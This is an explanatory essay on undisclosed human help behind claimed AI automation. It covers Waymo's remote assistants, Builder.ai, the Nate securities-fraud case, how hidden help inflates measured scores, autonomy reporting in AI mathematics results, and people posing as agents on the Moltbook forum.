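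In February 2026, Waymo denied using remote drivers. Its chief safety officer had told a Senate hearing that some of the company's remote staff worked in the Philippines, and many people took this to mean that workers overseas were driving the cars. In a letter to Senator Edward Markey, Waymo said it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time, half of them in the US (Hawkins, 2026, *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral*).

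Seventy people can't drive more than about 70 cars at once, so if Waymo's figure is right, most cars in its fleet of many hundreds must be driving themselves at any given moment. We can't infer from the figure how often the cars need advice, because 70 people could handle anywhere from a few requests an hour to 8,400, if each took 30 seconds.

Senator Markey asked seven autonomous vehicle companies (Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox) how often their remote staff intervene. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of them disclosed this. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published the replies on March 31 with a report, *Remote Backseat Operators*. The replies showed that staff qualifications and the network delays that companies accepted varied widely. Waymo was the only one of the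 seven that used staff overseas.

In a letter to the US road-safety regulator, Markey's office argued that the companies' refusal raised questions about how autonomous the cars really are. That seems fair, though a refusal doesn't show that interventions are frequent, since a company might keep a low number secret for commercial reasons. Because of the refusal, nobody outside the companies can work out an automation rate. Companies like to publish the number of miles driven without anyone in the driver's seat, but that number includes miles during which someone was helping from an office.

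Advice can also go wrong. TechYes (2026) mentions several safety incidents that involved remote assistants, including one in Austin, Texas, in which a Waymo car drove past a school bus when it should have stopped. Crash reports have started to separate out the role of remote staff. In July 2026 Tesla submitted four more reports on its automated driving system, one of which was categorized as a remote operator collision (Walford 2026, *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*). The label suggests that the person was controlling the car, not just advising it. Similar records for ordinary trips would be needed to show how much of the driving people do.

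### Builder.ai's 700 engineers

Builder.ai, a British start-up backed by Microsoft, promised to make building an app easy with the help of an AI called Natasha. When the company went bankrupt in 2025, news sites including Mashable and India's Business Standard reported that Natasha had really been 700 engineers in India.

Several former engineers interviewed for The Pragmatic Engineer's *Builder.ai did not "fake AI with 700 engineers"* denied the claim and described a real code generator, built by about 15 people, most of them in the UK. It sent each task to a language model, OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, to plan the work, then wrote tests, generated the code and submitted it only if it passed. In April 2024, the company demonstrated the generator in videos that cut out the few minutes it needed to finish.

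The company did employ a lot of developers. It had about 300 engineers of its own, many of whom were building internal versions of products like Zoom and Slack. Another 500 to 1,000 developers at outsourcing firms in India, Vietnam, Romania, Ukraine, Poland and elsewhere built apps for its customers. The figure of 700 probably came from this second group. But Builder.ai sold their work as a service, and as early as 2021 it advertised that Natasha worked with a "network of geeks".

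The rumour was also technically implausible. Even a good programmer might need 10 to 30 minutes to answer a request, and customers would notice the wait. If the company had told its engineers to reply within three minutes, the engineers would have used a language model themselves. By 2024 it was much easier to connect customers directly to the model than to route their requests through engineers.

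The former engineers aren't neutral, since the rumour could hurt their careers. But they gave specific details about the software, and the April 2024 videos show it generating code. There was very little evidence for the rumour. The Financial Times traced it to a post on X by a self-described crypto enthusiast with no history of reporting, and a finance writer then repeated it to more than 500,000 LinkedIn followers.

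The denial doesn't clear the company's management of a separate accusation about its revenue. According to the Financial Times, Builder.ai cut its estimate of 2024 revenue from $220 million to about $55 million and planned to cut its 2023 figure from $180 million to about $45 million. Lenders seized its remaining cash after an audit suggested that it had misled investors about its sales. False revenue figures have no bearing on whether the code generator worked.

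It is still unclear how much of each customer's app the generator wrote rather than the outsourced developers. The Pragmatic Engineer doesn't give a percentage, and the company's staff disagreed about whether its main product was the software or the development service. The newsletter had repeated the story about the 700 engineers a week before it published the correction.

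## How did a shopping app run by people pass its investors' tests?

Nate was a shopping app whose founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that AI completed its users' purchases. US authorities allege that workers, mostly in the Philippines, were typing in nearly all the orders when the investors bought their shares. At least one investor had an employee try the app before investing, and the employee's purchase seemed to work.

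In April 2025, in New York, the SEC sued Saniger and federal prosecutors charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud, each of which carries up to 20 years in prison. He pleaded not guilty (MLex, *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges over AI*, 2025), so the authorities' account is a set of allegations. The written messages that the SEC quotes with their dates are stronger evidence than its summaries of what Saniger said in meetings.

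### How Nate filled its orders

Nate promised to handle online checkout for shoppers. Someone who found a pair of trainers on a retailer's website would tap "buy" in the app, and Nate would choose the size, enter the billing and delivery details and confirm the order. It charged $1 a purchase.

According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), Nate's orders went to contractors who filled in the retailer's form by hand. In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that Saniger acquired AI technology from another company and hired data scientists to develop it, but that it could never complete purchases consistently and he instead used hundreds of "purchasing assistants" in a Philippine call centre.

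In October 2021 a natural disaster in the Philippines left Nate with a backlog of purchases. Saniger had an employee set up a second call centre in Romania as a backup, according to the indictment, as quoted by PhilSTAR Life. That autumn, before the holiday shopping season, he also told his engineers to build bots, programs that can complete purchases only on websites they have been set up to handle.

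The bots then handled a significant portion of the orders, but the SEC considers them much less advanced than the AI that Saniger had promised. In his pitch deck for the first investors, he had himself warned that bots crash whenever a shop adds a product or changes its design. He also assured one investor that Nate was "not a bot, or a combo of bots", according to *The First Real Test* (2026), a review of the case by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

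The Information reported in June 2022 that people completed between 60% and 100% of Nate's checkouts during 2021, but Nate called the figures "incorrect" (Sato, 2022, *Creators say shopping app Nate ran off with their promised earnings*). The range fits the SEC's account, in which people did almost everything until the autumn, when bots took over some of the work.

### What the investors checked

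Nate's first funding round ended in April 2020. Two venture capital funds, which the SEC calls Investor A and Investor B, invested $4 million each. The pitch deck that Investor A received described an assistant "able to transact online without human intervention". Before investing, Investor A had an employee use the app to buy something from an online shop.

The test purchase measured whether an order placed in the app reached the shop. It couldn't identify who had filled in the form, because the shop sends the same confirmation either way. In fact, a successful purchase was slight evidence against automation. Suppose the investor begins by thinking that software and hidden workers are equally likely. Suppose also that software completes 95% of purchases, the middle of the range that Saniger later gave, and that workers complete 99%. After one success, the probability that the app is automated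 is

0.5 × 0.95 ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 49%.

After ten successes in a row it falls to about 40%. I assumed the 99% for illustration, but no number of successes is evidence for software over people if people are at least as reliable.

The same employee then asked about Nate's "failure rate today", meaning how often a person had to step in. In late February 2020 Saniger replied that the success rate ranged from 93% to 97%, and was above 99% on the sites Nate's target customers used most. The SEC alleges that people were completing virtually all orders at the time.

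This check showed only what Saniger was willing to write. A careful reader could have noticed two gaps in his answer. The employee asked about human involvement, but he answered about "success", which could include orders a worker completed. He also gave the 93% to 97% range on the assumption that Nate "had a user base that fairly represents the entire world", which makes it sound more like an estimate than a measurement. Presto's 95% figure was misleading in a similar way because it left out the company's off-site workers. The employee could instead have asked how many of last week's orders no person had touched.

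Saniger also gave product demonstrations, and the SEC alleges that he required engineers to be on standby so that any test purchase would go through. If so, the demonstrations showed how well a prepared team could fill in a form while an investor watched.

Saniger allegedly gave the engineers a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers could complete their orders promptly. An investor who used the app privately at home, but ordered from a listed address, therefore wouldn't have learned how quickly Nate served other customers. Placing more orders from the same account wouldn't have helped, since they would all have received the same special treatment.

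Questioning the staff might not have worked either. Saniger allegedly told the automation engineers not to discuss their progress with other employees, so most people at Nate didn't know how well the AI worked, and even an honest employee could have given an investor a wrong answer.

Nate's internal "automation rate dashboard" displayed the number that investors wanted, but prosecutors allege that Saniger restricted access to the dashboard and told employees that the data was a "trade secret". On June 11, 2021, an employee who worked on automation confirmed to him in a Slack message that the rate was "essentially zero".

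That same month Nate closed its second funding round, in which investors bought about $34 million of shares. Investor A put in another $5.4 million, and Saniger sold $3 million of his own shares to one of the other investors. In the new pitch deck, Nate said its neural networks could "transact on websites in the same way consumers do".

### The ten-second claim

Saniger told Investor B that the average order took only 10 seconds to process, a claim that was easy to check from outside. According to the SEC, manual processing took substantially longer.

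The Information described the job as a minute or two of data entry for a shopper, and reported that orders sometimes went through hours after the customer tapped "buy". If just one order in 100 waited an hour, that alone would add 36 seconds to a 10-second average. An investor could have placed a dozen orders and compared the time of each tap with the time on the shop's confirmation email.

The Information described orders from 2021, but Saniger made the claim during the earlier funding round, when only selected users had the app. The SEC alleges that people were processing the orders even then. Investors on the VIP list would also have seen shorter delays than other customers, although even an engineer standing by would have struggled to fill in an unfamiliar checkout form in 10 seconds.

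Slow orders would have contradicted a specific claim, and Saniger would have had to explain them. But an order's speed couldn't prove whether a hidden worker or AI had placed it, because queues and slow shop websites can delay software, and a simple bot can be fast without AI.

People with direct knowledge of Nate's practices eventually described them to The Information. Saniger reportedly still maintained that people completed purchases only in certain "edge cases". Nate failed to raise its next round of funding and closed in January 2023, and its investors lost almost all of their investment.

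### Why the case is ordinary securities fraud

The SEC accuses Saniger of breaking the general rules against securities fraud, not a law specific to AI. Those rules cover the sale of shares in private start-ups. They forbid a seller to make false statements about material facts, or to leave out facts that buyers need in order not to be misled. For its main charge, the SEC must also show that Saniger knew his statements were false or was reckless about whether they were true. Negligence is enough for parts of the other charge.

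The SEC doesn't have to prove that investors relied on the statements, as a private investor suing for damages usually would, so the weakness of the investors' tests is not in itself a defence.

A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Nate's shoppers received the same trainers whoever filled in the form, but the difference matters to an investor because it affects how much labour the business needs as it grows. If a worker needs three minutes for each order, they can complete at most 20 orders an hour, which bring in $20 in fees, and a million orders take 50,000 hours of work. Software could handle the same million orders with little extra labour. The SEC similarly argues that the claim about neural networks would have shaped an investor's view of how "scalable" the technology was.

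The pitch deck described what the app could already do, and Investor A's employee asked about the failure rate "today". Saniger's lawyers could argue that people who invest in a young company are betting on its plans and know the product is unfinished, but that argument would be stronger if he had only promised future automation.

Nate did automate some purchases, but only after both funding rounds had closed, so the bots don't make its earlier statements true. Combs (2025), in *Founder who used Filipino workers instead of AI to run app charged*, quotes court documents that describe contractors completing orders at some times and bots at others.

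The authorities' descriptions vary slightly. The SEC alleges in different places that "all", "virtually all" or "most, if not all" orders needed manual work, while prosecutors put the automation rate at "effectively zero percent". The difference may matter to a jury, but even a true rate of 2% or 3% would be far below 93%.

Quinn Emanuel places the case in a series of SEC actions against companies that misdescribed their technology, some of which had nothing to do with AI:

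| Company | What the SEC alleged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Theranos, blood tests (2018) | Its own device could run only a few tests, and it processed most samples on modified commercial machines | Founder Elizabeth Holmes settled, with a $500,000 penalty and a ten-year ban from running public companies |
| Nikola, electric and hydrogen vehicles (2021) | A video seemed to show a prototype driving, when it was rolling downhill | The company paid $125 million |
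| Delphia and Global Predictions, investment advice (2024) | They advertised AI abilities that they didn't have | Penalties of $225,000 and $175,000 |
| Kubient, advertising software (2024) | Its chief executive fabricated results for an AI fraud detector | He pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case and received a sentence of a year and a day |

Theranos is the closest parallel to Nate. Its customers received real test results, as Nate's received real shoes, but the advertised technology wasn't responsible for either. Nikola's video resembles Nate's demonstrations because investors saw something real and drew the wrong conclusion about what caused it.

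### How Nate differs from Delphia and Global Predictions

Delphia claimed that its AI could "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big", and Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". The SEC alleged that neither company had the AI abilities it advertised. In Nate's case, the SEC also alleges that people did the work and that the founder took steps to hide them.

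The SEC needed to compare the two advisers' advertising with what their systems did. Against Saniger, it can also use the VIP list, the engineers on standby and the restricted dashboard, which are hard to explain as a misunderstanding about what counts as AI. Concealment like this helps to prove that someone knew the claims were false.

The SEC charged Delphia and Global Predictions under a different law, the Investment Advisers Act, which covers what advisers tell their clients. It also faulted them for lacking procedures to catch such misstatements. Both firms settled without admitting or denying the findings, and their penalties were small compared with the more than $42 million that Saniger allegedly raised.

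### Will Saniger be the first to stand trial?

Quinn Emanuel calls this the first case about AI claims to investors that is heading for trial rather than a settlement. When a firm settles without admitting anything, no court decides how false a claim about AI has to be to break the law, or how much investors care how a product works as long as it does. Kubient's chief executive pleaded guilty, so that case didn't answer those questions either.

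A trial would matter, but perhaps less than the law firm suggests, because it is well established that lying about technology can be fraud. Juries have convicted Holmes and Nikola's founder, Trevor Milton, of fraud over claims about their companies, although Milton later received a presidential pardon. Saniger's trial would probably be decided on narrower questions, such as what he meant by 93% and what his engineers had told him by then.

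Saniger may also never stand trial, since he could change his plea and the SEC could settle its civil suit. *SEC and DOJ Warm Up to Enforcement over AI Washing* (Leiva, Kernisky and Magee, July 2025) described the criminal and civil cases as dormant because he lived in Spain and the SEC hadn't served him with its complaint. He later waived extradition, and the court released him on a $250,000 bond that allows him to live in Spain.

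As of June 2026, the criminal court expected pretrial motions in September and had scheduled a status conference for November 5. No verdict, plea deal or trial date seems to have been publicly reported by early December. In the civil case, the SEC (2025) wants Saniger to give up his gains with interest, pay a penalty and be banned from serving as a company officer or director. Prosecutors also want to seize the proceeds of the alleged fraud.

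In October 2026 the SEC's enforcement chief, David Woodcock, told Reuters that the agency was examining what AI companies disclose to investors, according to EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action*. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* adds that SEC lawyers are looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly.

### What are Nate's customers owed?

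The two cases concern money that investors lost, so neither is likely to compensate shoppers. Delphia's clients had more protection from the SEC because Delphia was an investment adviser and made its false claims to them. Someone who buys shoes through an app has to rely on consumer law.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission enforces the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids businesses to deceive consumers. Individuals can't sue under that act, though many states have similar laws that let them. Here too the false claim must be material, but the test is whether it was likely to affect a shopper's decision. Many people who paid $1 to avoid a form wouldn't care who filled it in. They might care that the order went through hours later, when the shop could have sold out, or that call-centre workers were handling their contact and payment details when they had reason to think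 only software would.

The clearest losses customers reported had little to do with AI. Nate rewarded people who promoted the app with credit they could spend but not withdraw, such as $500 for persuading 50 people to sign up and follow their lists. The credit disappeared in December 2022. One user, Libby Rasmussen, told Sato that she lost more than $500, and another creator wrote that they had had $4,000 left. Nate told them in an email that it had disabled the credit "for now", and the company closed the following month.

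Nate closed through an assignment for the benefit of creditors, in which a failing company hands over its assets to be sold to pay its debts. Creators may have had a claim in that process if the programme's terms made the credit a debt, regardless of whether Nate's AI worked.

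## How far can undisclosed human help raise a measured score?

Nate's workers allegedly placed nearly every order, but a company can inflate a score with much less human help if people do the tasks the machine would get wrong.

Suppose people do a share h of the tasks. The machine gets a fraction a of its own tasks right, and the people get a fraction p of theirs right. The reported accuracy is then

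(1 − h) × a + h × p.

Suppose a system that reads handwritten forms processes 70% of them itself and reads 92% of those correctly. It sends the other 30%, the least legible, to people, who read 97% correctly. The company reports 0.7 × 0.92 + 0.3 × 0.97 = 93.5%. If the machine would have read only half of the least legible forms correctly, its own accuracy is 0.7 × 0.92 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 79.4%. A customer who expected six or seven mistakes in every 100 forms would get about 21 from the machine alone.

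### Why a small share of human work can mislead most

The help adds h × (p − m) to the score, where m is the accuracy the machine would have had on the tasks humans did. In the example that is 0.3 × 0.47, or 14.1 percentage points. The machine's accuracy on the other tasks doesn't affect the gain.

If people do only 5% of the forms, chosen at random, the score rises by less than one point, from 79.4% to 80.3%. But if a better machine reads 95% of forms correctly and people do exactly the 5% it would misread, the score rises from 95% to 99.85%, and errors fall from one form in 20 to about one in 670. The company could truthfully say that the system handles 95% of forms without help, and most readers would conclude that people contribute little to the score.

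Software that refers cases to humans when its confidence is low, as Amazon says its checkout system does, tends to produce this pattern, because the uncertain cases are often the ones it would get wrong. This design is sensible, but it makes the human share look less important than it is.

Hidden human help can raise scores even more on long tasks. Suppose a job has 20 steps, the machine does each step correctly 95% of the time, and one error ruins the job. The machine alone finishes 36% of jobs (0.95²⁰). If a person may fix the first error in each job, that rises to 74%. The person corrects about 3% of the steps and roughly doubles the success rate.

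### Picking the best attempt

People can also raise a score without doing any of the work, by picking a successful attempt from several AI attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, at least one of k attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. With s = 30% and five attempts, that is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%.

The 83% figure assumes that the attempts are independent and that the person can recognise a correct answer. If the machine can never solve a certain problem, it will fail all five times, and if the person picks at random, the score falls back to 30%. The person therefore supplies knowledge that the machine may lack. If a program does the picking, for example by checking each proof automatically, then 83% is a fair measure of the machine, although it takes up to five times as much computation.

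In February 2026 a group of mathematicians released First Proof, ten problems from their own research whose solutions they had not yet published. Google DeepMind entered its AI agent Aletheia, which it ran on two base models. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung et al., 2026) reports that one version solved four problems and the other five, and that taking the better answer to each problem gave six solutions. Two independent attempts with those success rates would together be expected to solve about seven, but both versions returned no solution to the same four problems.

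DeepMind's team disclosed the best-of-two rule and published the raw prompts and outputs. They didn't edit the proofs, but they admit that they used their own expertise to choose a preferred solution for each problem. They also warn that letting an expert choose among many attempts offers a "potentially huge performance advantage". One of the six proofs is debatable, because two of the seven experts who read it thought it was incomplete.

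OpenAI's entry involved more kinds of help. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that staff sometimes suggested that the model retry strategies that had looked promising, and asked it to expand or clarify parts of some proofs after experts had commented. For some problems, OpenAI submitted "the best of a few attempts, selected by human judgment". It thought at least five of its ten proofs were probably correct, and withdrew its confidence in a sixth. It also said the process was not a properly controlled evaluation. Readers can't tell what the model would have scored alone, because OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts it made or which proofs received hints.

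Scientific American noted at the time that it was unclear how much human help the AI systems had received in the first round. The organisers ran the second round themselves, with no human interaction once the systems had started. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) lists the first round's autonomy as "Not verified" and the second's as "Near-guaranteed". In the second round, expert referees passed at least one solution to seven of the ten problems. That total combines four systems, so any one system solved at most seven.

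### Which figures repair a claim?

A company that reports 93.5% can make the number much more useful by adding a few others.

| Extra figure | What it reveals | What it can still hide |
|---|---|---|
| Automation rate | How many tasks no person touched | How hard the remaining tasks were |
| Number of attempts per task | How much of the score may come from picking | Whether a person or a program did the picking |
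| Human minutes per task | How much work people did on the tasks they touched | A brief hint that solved the problem |

The number of minutes people spend helping matters because the automation rate doesn't reflect it. Facebook's assistant M had an automation rate of zero because a contractor approved or wrote every reply, and the rate would have been zero whether each reply took five seconds or four minutes.

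The automation rate also isn't enough to determine the machine's own accuracy. In the forms example, even if the company reveals that people read 30% of the forms and how accurately they read them, the machine alone could have scored anywhere from 64.4%, if it would have misread every form it handed over, to 94.4%, if it would have read all of those correctly. Finding out requires running the machine on those forms without human help.

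When a system declines the hard tasks, the share of tasks it answers and its accuracy on them are enough to estimate how far hidden human help could raise its score. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) reports that Aletheia answered fewer than 60% of the questions in a set of PhD-level exercises and got more than 82% of those answers right, which suggests it solved about half of the set. If DeepMind had secretly given the unanswered questions to mathematicians who were right 97% of the time, it could have reported a score of nearly 90%.

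### Did a person help Deep Blue?

When IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, he suspected that a person had intervened. His suspicion had some basis in experience, since he had easily beaten the program's predecessor, Deep Thought, eight years earlier (Schaeffer and Plaat, 1997, *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*). In the 1997 match, Deep Blue gave up a short-term advantage in a way that he and other strong players thought was too subtle for a computer. A single human move among the few hundred in a match could decide a game.

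IBM denied the accusation and said that people had intervened only between games, to fix bugs, as the rules allowed. But the company refused a rematch, dismantled the machine, and didn't release its detailed logs until afterwards, according to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, and each decision made people more suspicious.

The later evidence favours IBM. ChessBase's *Deep Blue's cheating move* reanalysed the games using the logs and Komodo 8, a much stronger modern chess program. Modern programs also pick the move that Kasparov's supporters found suspicious in the second game, so a machine could have chosen it without human help.

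Another explanation that involves no human help is a software bug, which one of Deep Blue's designers blamed for the puzzling move, according to Chess Daily News. That fits badly with the finding that today's programs would play the same move. But the two explanations may be about different moves, since accounts differ on whether the move came late in the first game or early in the second.

The logs came from the accused party and appeared late, so they can't satisfy a determined sceptic. Independent observers could have settled the question in 1997 by watching the machine and its operators and taking a copy of the log after each game.

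### Were people patching GPT-3's answers?

In March 2022 the AI sceptic Gary Smith, writing for Mind Matters, accused OpenAI of having people clean up the answers of its language model GPT-3. In January he had asked it four times whether it was safe to walk downstairs backwards with his eyes closed, and got contradictory answers. In March it advised against it both times he asked. Other answers improved overnight. When he asked whether to start a campfire with a match or a bat, GPT-3 gave no definite answer one day and recommended the match the next.

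Smith had read that OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to label data for a version of GPT-3 called InstructGPT. He concluded that they were rewriting bad answers soon after users saw them. As confirmation, he pointed out that GPT-3 still gave an evasive answer to the slightly different question of whether a box or a match was better for starting a fire.

The blog post *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) repeated the accusation and later added a correction. When the reporter Katyanna Quach asked OpenAI, a spokesperson replied that the company "does not hire copywriters to edit generated answers". Smith then said he had been mistaken.

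Readers offered better explanations for what he saw. GPT-3 picks its words partly at random, so the same question can produce a good answer one time and a bad one the next. One reader asked the campfire question several times and got different answers. The same reader pointed out that users could see the probability the model assigned to each word, which OpenAI would have had to fake if people were writing the replies.

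Chance doesn't explain everything. In the discussion *Humans pretending to be robots pretending to be human*, a reader found that the model now gave Smith's answer every time when asked about adding sour milk to grape juice. The reader also noticed that OpenAI had changed the default model to one trained with human feedback, which would account for much of the improvement since January.

The dispute settled the main accusation, because the accuser withdrew it and other explanations fit the evidence. It didn't establish whether Smith's questions, or something close to them, had entered the training data. If they had, his questions would have been as poor a test as the SWE-bench Verified problems that some models had memorised. Whatever the cause, a tester should ask each question many times, since a single answer per day can't show whether a model has been corrected or was right by chance.

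### A real flamingo in an AI competition

Smith wrongly accused OpenAI of passing off human work as AI output, but the photographer Miles Astray did do this in 2024. He entered a real photograph in the AI category of the 1839 Awards, a photography competition. It showed a flamingo in Aruba that seemed to have no head because it was bending to scratch its belly. CBS News reported that the photograph won third place from the jury and also won the public vote.

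Astray then told the organisers that the photograph was real. He said he wanted to prove that "human-made content has not lost its relevance", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *How a Real Photo of a Flamingo Snuck Into—and Won*. The organisers withdrew the prize, as ArtReview's *Real photograph wins AI photography award, gets disqualified* reports.

One of the organisers, Lily Fierman, told CBS News that the picture was "just surreal enough to feel like it was created by AI". The judges had been looking for the strangeness they expected of AI, and the photograph had it. The episode shows that the competition had no effective check on who or what made its entries. If Astray had kept quiet, the result would have been a small piece of evidence about how good AI images had become. It doesn't show that photographs generally beat AI images, because he selected a picture he thought was perfect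 for the purpose.

### How do AI results in mathematics describe the human part?

A computer-checked proof is correct no matter how much human help the AI had. The proof checker Lean tests whether each logical step is valid, not who came up with it, so separate evidence is needed to show who deserves credit and what the AI can do on its own.

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. He wrote that he had found the proof "working with Claude" (Yates 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). *After the heroes* (McBurnett 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean code, which the Lean community certified within a day, and quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The quote suggests that Alpöge contributed more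 earlier on, but it doesn't show whether Claude could have found the proof without him.

OpenAI gave much more detail about its machines when it published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, that September. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) lists about 10,000 AI agents working at once, 2.7 million messages between them and 88 hours of work, plus 17 hours to write and check the Lean version. These figures don't include the work people contributed. According to De Toffoli and Duede's *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the release started a heated dispute about how much of the credit belonged to human mathematicians.

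For smaller results, there are counts from a public wiki that the mathematician Terence Tao set up to track AI work on the problems left by Paul Erdős. By the end of June 2026, it listed 116 problems under human–AI collaboration and 118 entries in categories where the human part was "non-significant". In 61 of those 118, the AI's solution had comparable work in the literature. *From Solvers to Research*, which reports these counts, notes that the categories overlap and that the wiki doesn't record how many problems AI systems tried and failed to solve.

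In January 2026 an AI system called Aristotle produced a Lean proof for Erdős problem 728. Some people thought a later output had built on a human's mathematical observation, which would have meant the result wasn't autonomous. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) explains that this was a misunderstanding and that Tao's support helped convince people. The discussion was in a public thread, so others could check it.

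*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) summarises a lecture in which Tao criticised the evidence more broadly. He complained that developers announce successes but not failures, often leave out the number of attempts and the cost, and don't publish the prompts that would show how far experts steered the search. He also worried that some solutions already existed in the literature.

Adamczewski and Bloom designed a test to avoid most of these problems. They chose 68 unsolved conjectures in advance and gave five AI systems one attempt at each, with a budget of $300 and no human guidance. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the others solved none. These low scores don't show that people were secretly behind the announced results, because Bloom had picked the hardest and most interesting problems, the systems had to write their proofs in Lean, and some of the announced results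 came from unreleased models with far more computing power.

OpenAI's October collection has the opposite weakness. It posed about 4,000 problems and published 372 families of results, but dividing one number by the other doesn't give a success rate, because a family can contain several theorems and OpenAI chose what to include. Feng and colleagues gave a full count for a smaller project. In December 2025 DeepMind ran Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems that a public database listed as open. It returned 212 candidate solutions, and human experts found 13 that correctly answered the question Erdős meant to ask. Only four of those, two of them partial, seemed to be new. Someone who saw only the four wouldn't know that Aletheia had also produced 137 seriously flawed answers, which people had to weed out.

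### Logs of human help

Some papers describe what people did at each stage. In *Formally Verified Autoresearch for Analyzing the Expressivity of Multi-Head Attention* (2026), an AI agent proved theorems about a component of language models with no human input between the first prompt and the finished answer. But people decided to look for an explicit counterexample, which the agent hadn't produced on its own. The agent found one with 128 bits after a one-line instruction, and got down to 10 bits after further requests for smaller examples. People also chose the final theorems and checked that the Lean versions matched the intended claims. The project as a whole was therefore not autonomous, though the agent's work on the proofs was.

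*MatHarness* (2026), on a materials science research system, sorts interventions by type, such as supplying missing facts, correcting a simulation or changing the research goal. Its case study records two changes of goal, one that revised the main thesis and one that split the work into two papers. A simple count of interventions would give each the same weight as a corrected software setting.

A record of human time is also useful. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports 37 hours and 21 minutes of human attention, nearly a third of the project's 116 hours and 40 minutes, nights included. The author met the agents about once a day to rule on major design decisions and vetoed one design, but no human reviewed any proof. A veto may take only minutes, so time alone would understate its importance.

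### Scales for reporting autonomy

Several groups have proposed standard labels. Feng and colleagues model theirs on the levels used for self-driving cars. A letter gives the source of the main mathematical ideas: H if they came mainly from people, C if people and AI both contributed something essential, and A if they came from AI without essential human help. A number from 0 to 4 rates the importance of the result. They rate Aletheia's solution to Erdős problem 1051 as A1, meaning that AI did the mathematics but the novelty was minor. The separate number keeps readers from assuming that a fully autonomous result is an important one.

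Three other proposals use numbered levels. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) has six, defined by how much people intervene. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) has five, based on who controls the work, carries it out and validates the results. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) also has five, based on how deeply researchers integrate AI into their work.

| Scale | What "level 4" means |
|---|---|
| *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* | AI runs a research programme within a broad field that people have chosen; level 5 is higher |
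| *AutoResearch AI* | AI works autonomously; this is the top level |
| *The Agentic Researcher* | AI runs experiments in a loop from a research plan, while a person steers and audits; this is the top level |

A claim of "level 4 autonomy" is therefore meaningless without the name of the scale. Researchers also assign these levels to their own work, and a single label can't describe a project whose stages had different amounts of help. *From Solvers to Research* instead recommends a history of interventions that records who chose the problem, supplied definitions, picked among the machine's attempts, made corrections and wrote the paper, along with the targets the system attempted and the attempts that failed. Autonomy labels would remain only as descriptions of what the researchers claim.

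## What did people posing as AI agents on Moltbook do to claims about AI behaviour?

Moltbook is a forum meant only for AI agents, programs that use a language model to act on their owners' behalf. Some people posed as agents there or told their agents what to post, so the forum's most famous posts can't be used as evidence of what AI does unprompted. Researchers still disagree about how many posts people wrote, with estimates ranging from 6% of a small general sample to two thirds of the most popular posts. The best-known study is based only on when accounts posted.

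### How an agent posts, and how a person can

Moltbook, which opened on January 28, 2026, looks much like Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and themed communities. Most of its agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to files and tools on the owner's computer. One text file, SOUL.md, describes the agent's personality, and another holds its memories.

Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) explain in *Form Without Function* that an agent joins Moltbook by sending a registration request, and its owner confirms the account by email and with a post on X. OpenClaw then wakes the agent on a schedule called the heartbeat. Each time, the agent fetches a checklist from Moltbook and works through it, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or writing a post. The checklist initially set the interval between visits at about four hours, and Moltbook shortened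 it to 30 minutes on February 5.

Owners influence what their agents post. They can write opinions and favourite subjects into an agent's files, and *When Agents Talk* (2026) calls the result a "programmable persona". They can also tell the agent to post about something immediately. In both cases a model writes the words, but a person has chosen some or all of the subject.

A person can also post on Moltbook without using an AI, which is reverse impersonation in the strict sense. Moltbook accepts posts as ordinary web requests, so anyone with an account's key can type the text and send it.

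### The claims that made the forum famous

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered within three days. Some posts debated whether agents were conscious, and others announced that humanity was obsolete. A religion called Crustafarianism appeared, based on lobsters and moulting, and agents seemed to be inventing a private language. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity", meaning the point at which AI progress escapes human control. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called it "genuinely the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently.

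Academics made similar claims. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues concluded from nine days of posts that agents "spontaneously develop governance, economies, tribal identities, and organized religion".

All these claims assume that no human wrote or ordered the posts, which people soon began to doubt. Li reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several viral screenshots came from human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never appeared on Moltbook. *On Moltbook* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes an MIT Technology Review article reporting that people posing as bots had written many of the viral comments.

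In one case, an account calling itself Grok, the name of Elon Musk's chatbot, posted a tender message about Musk. The real Grok account on X had verified that account. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Moltbook*, someone later admitted to arranging this with "an exploit", perhaps just by asking Grok on X to confirm the account.

### What the security researchers found

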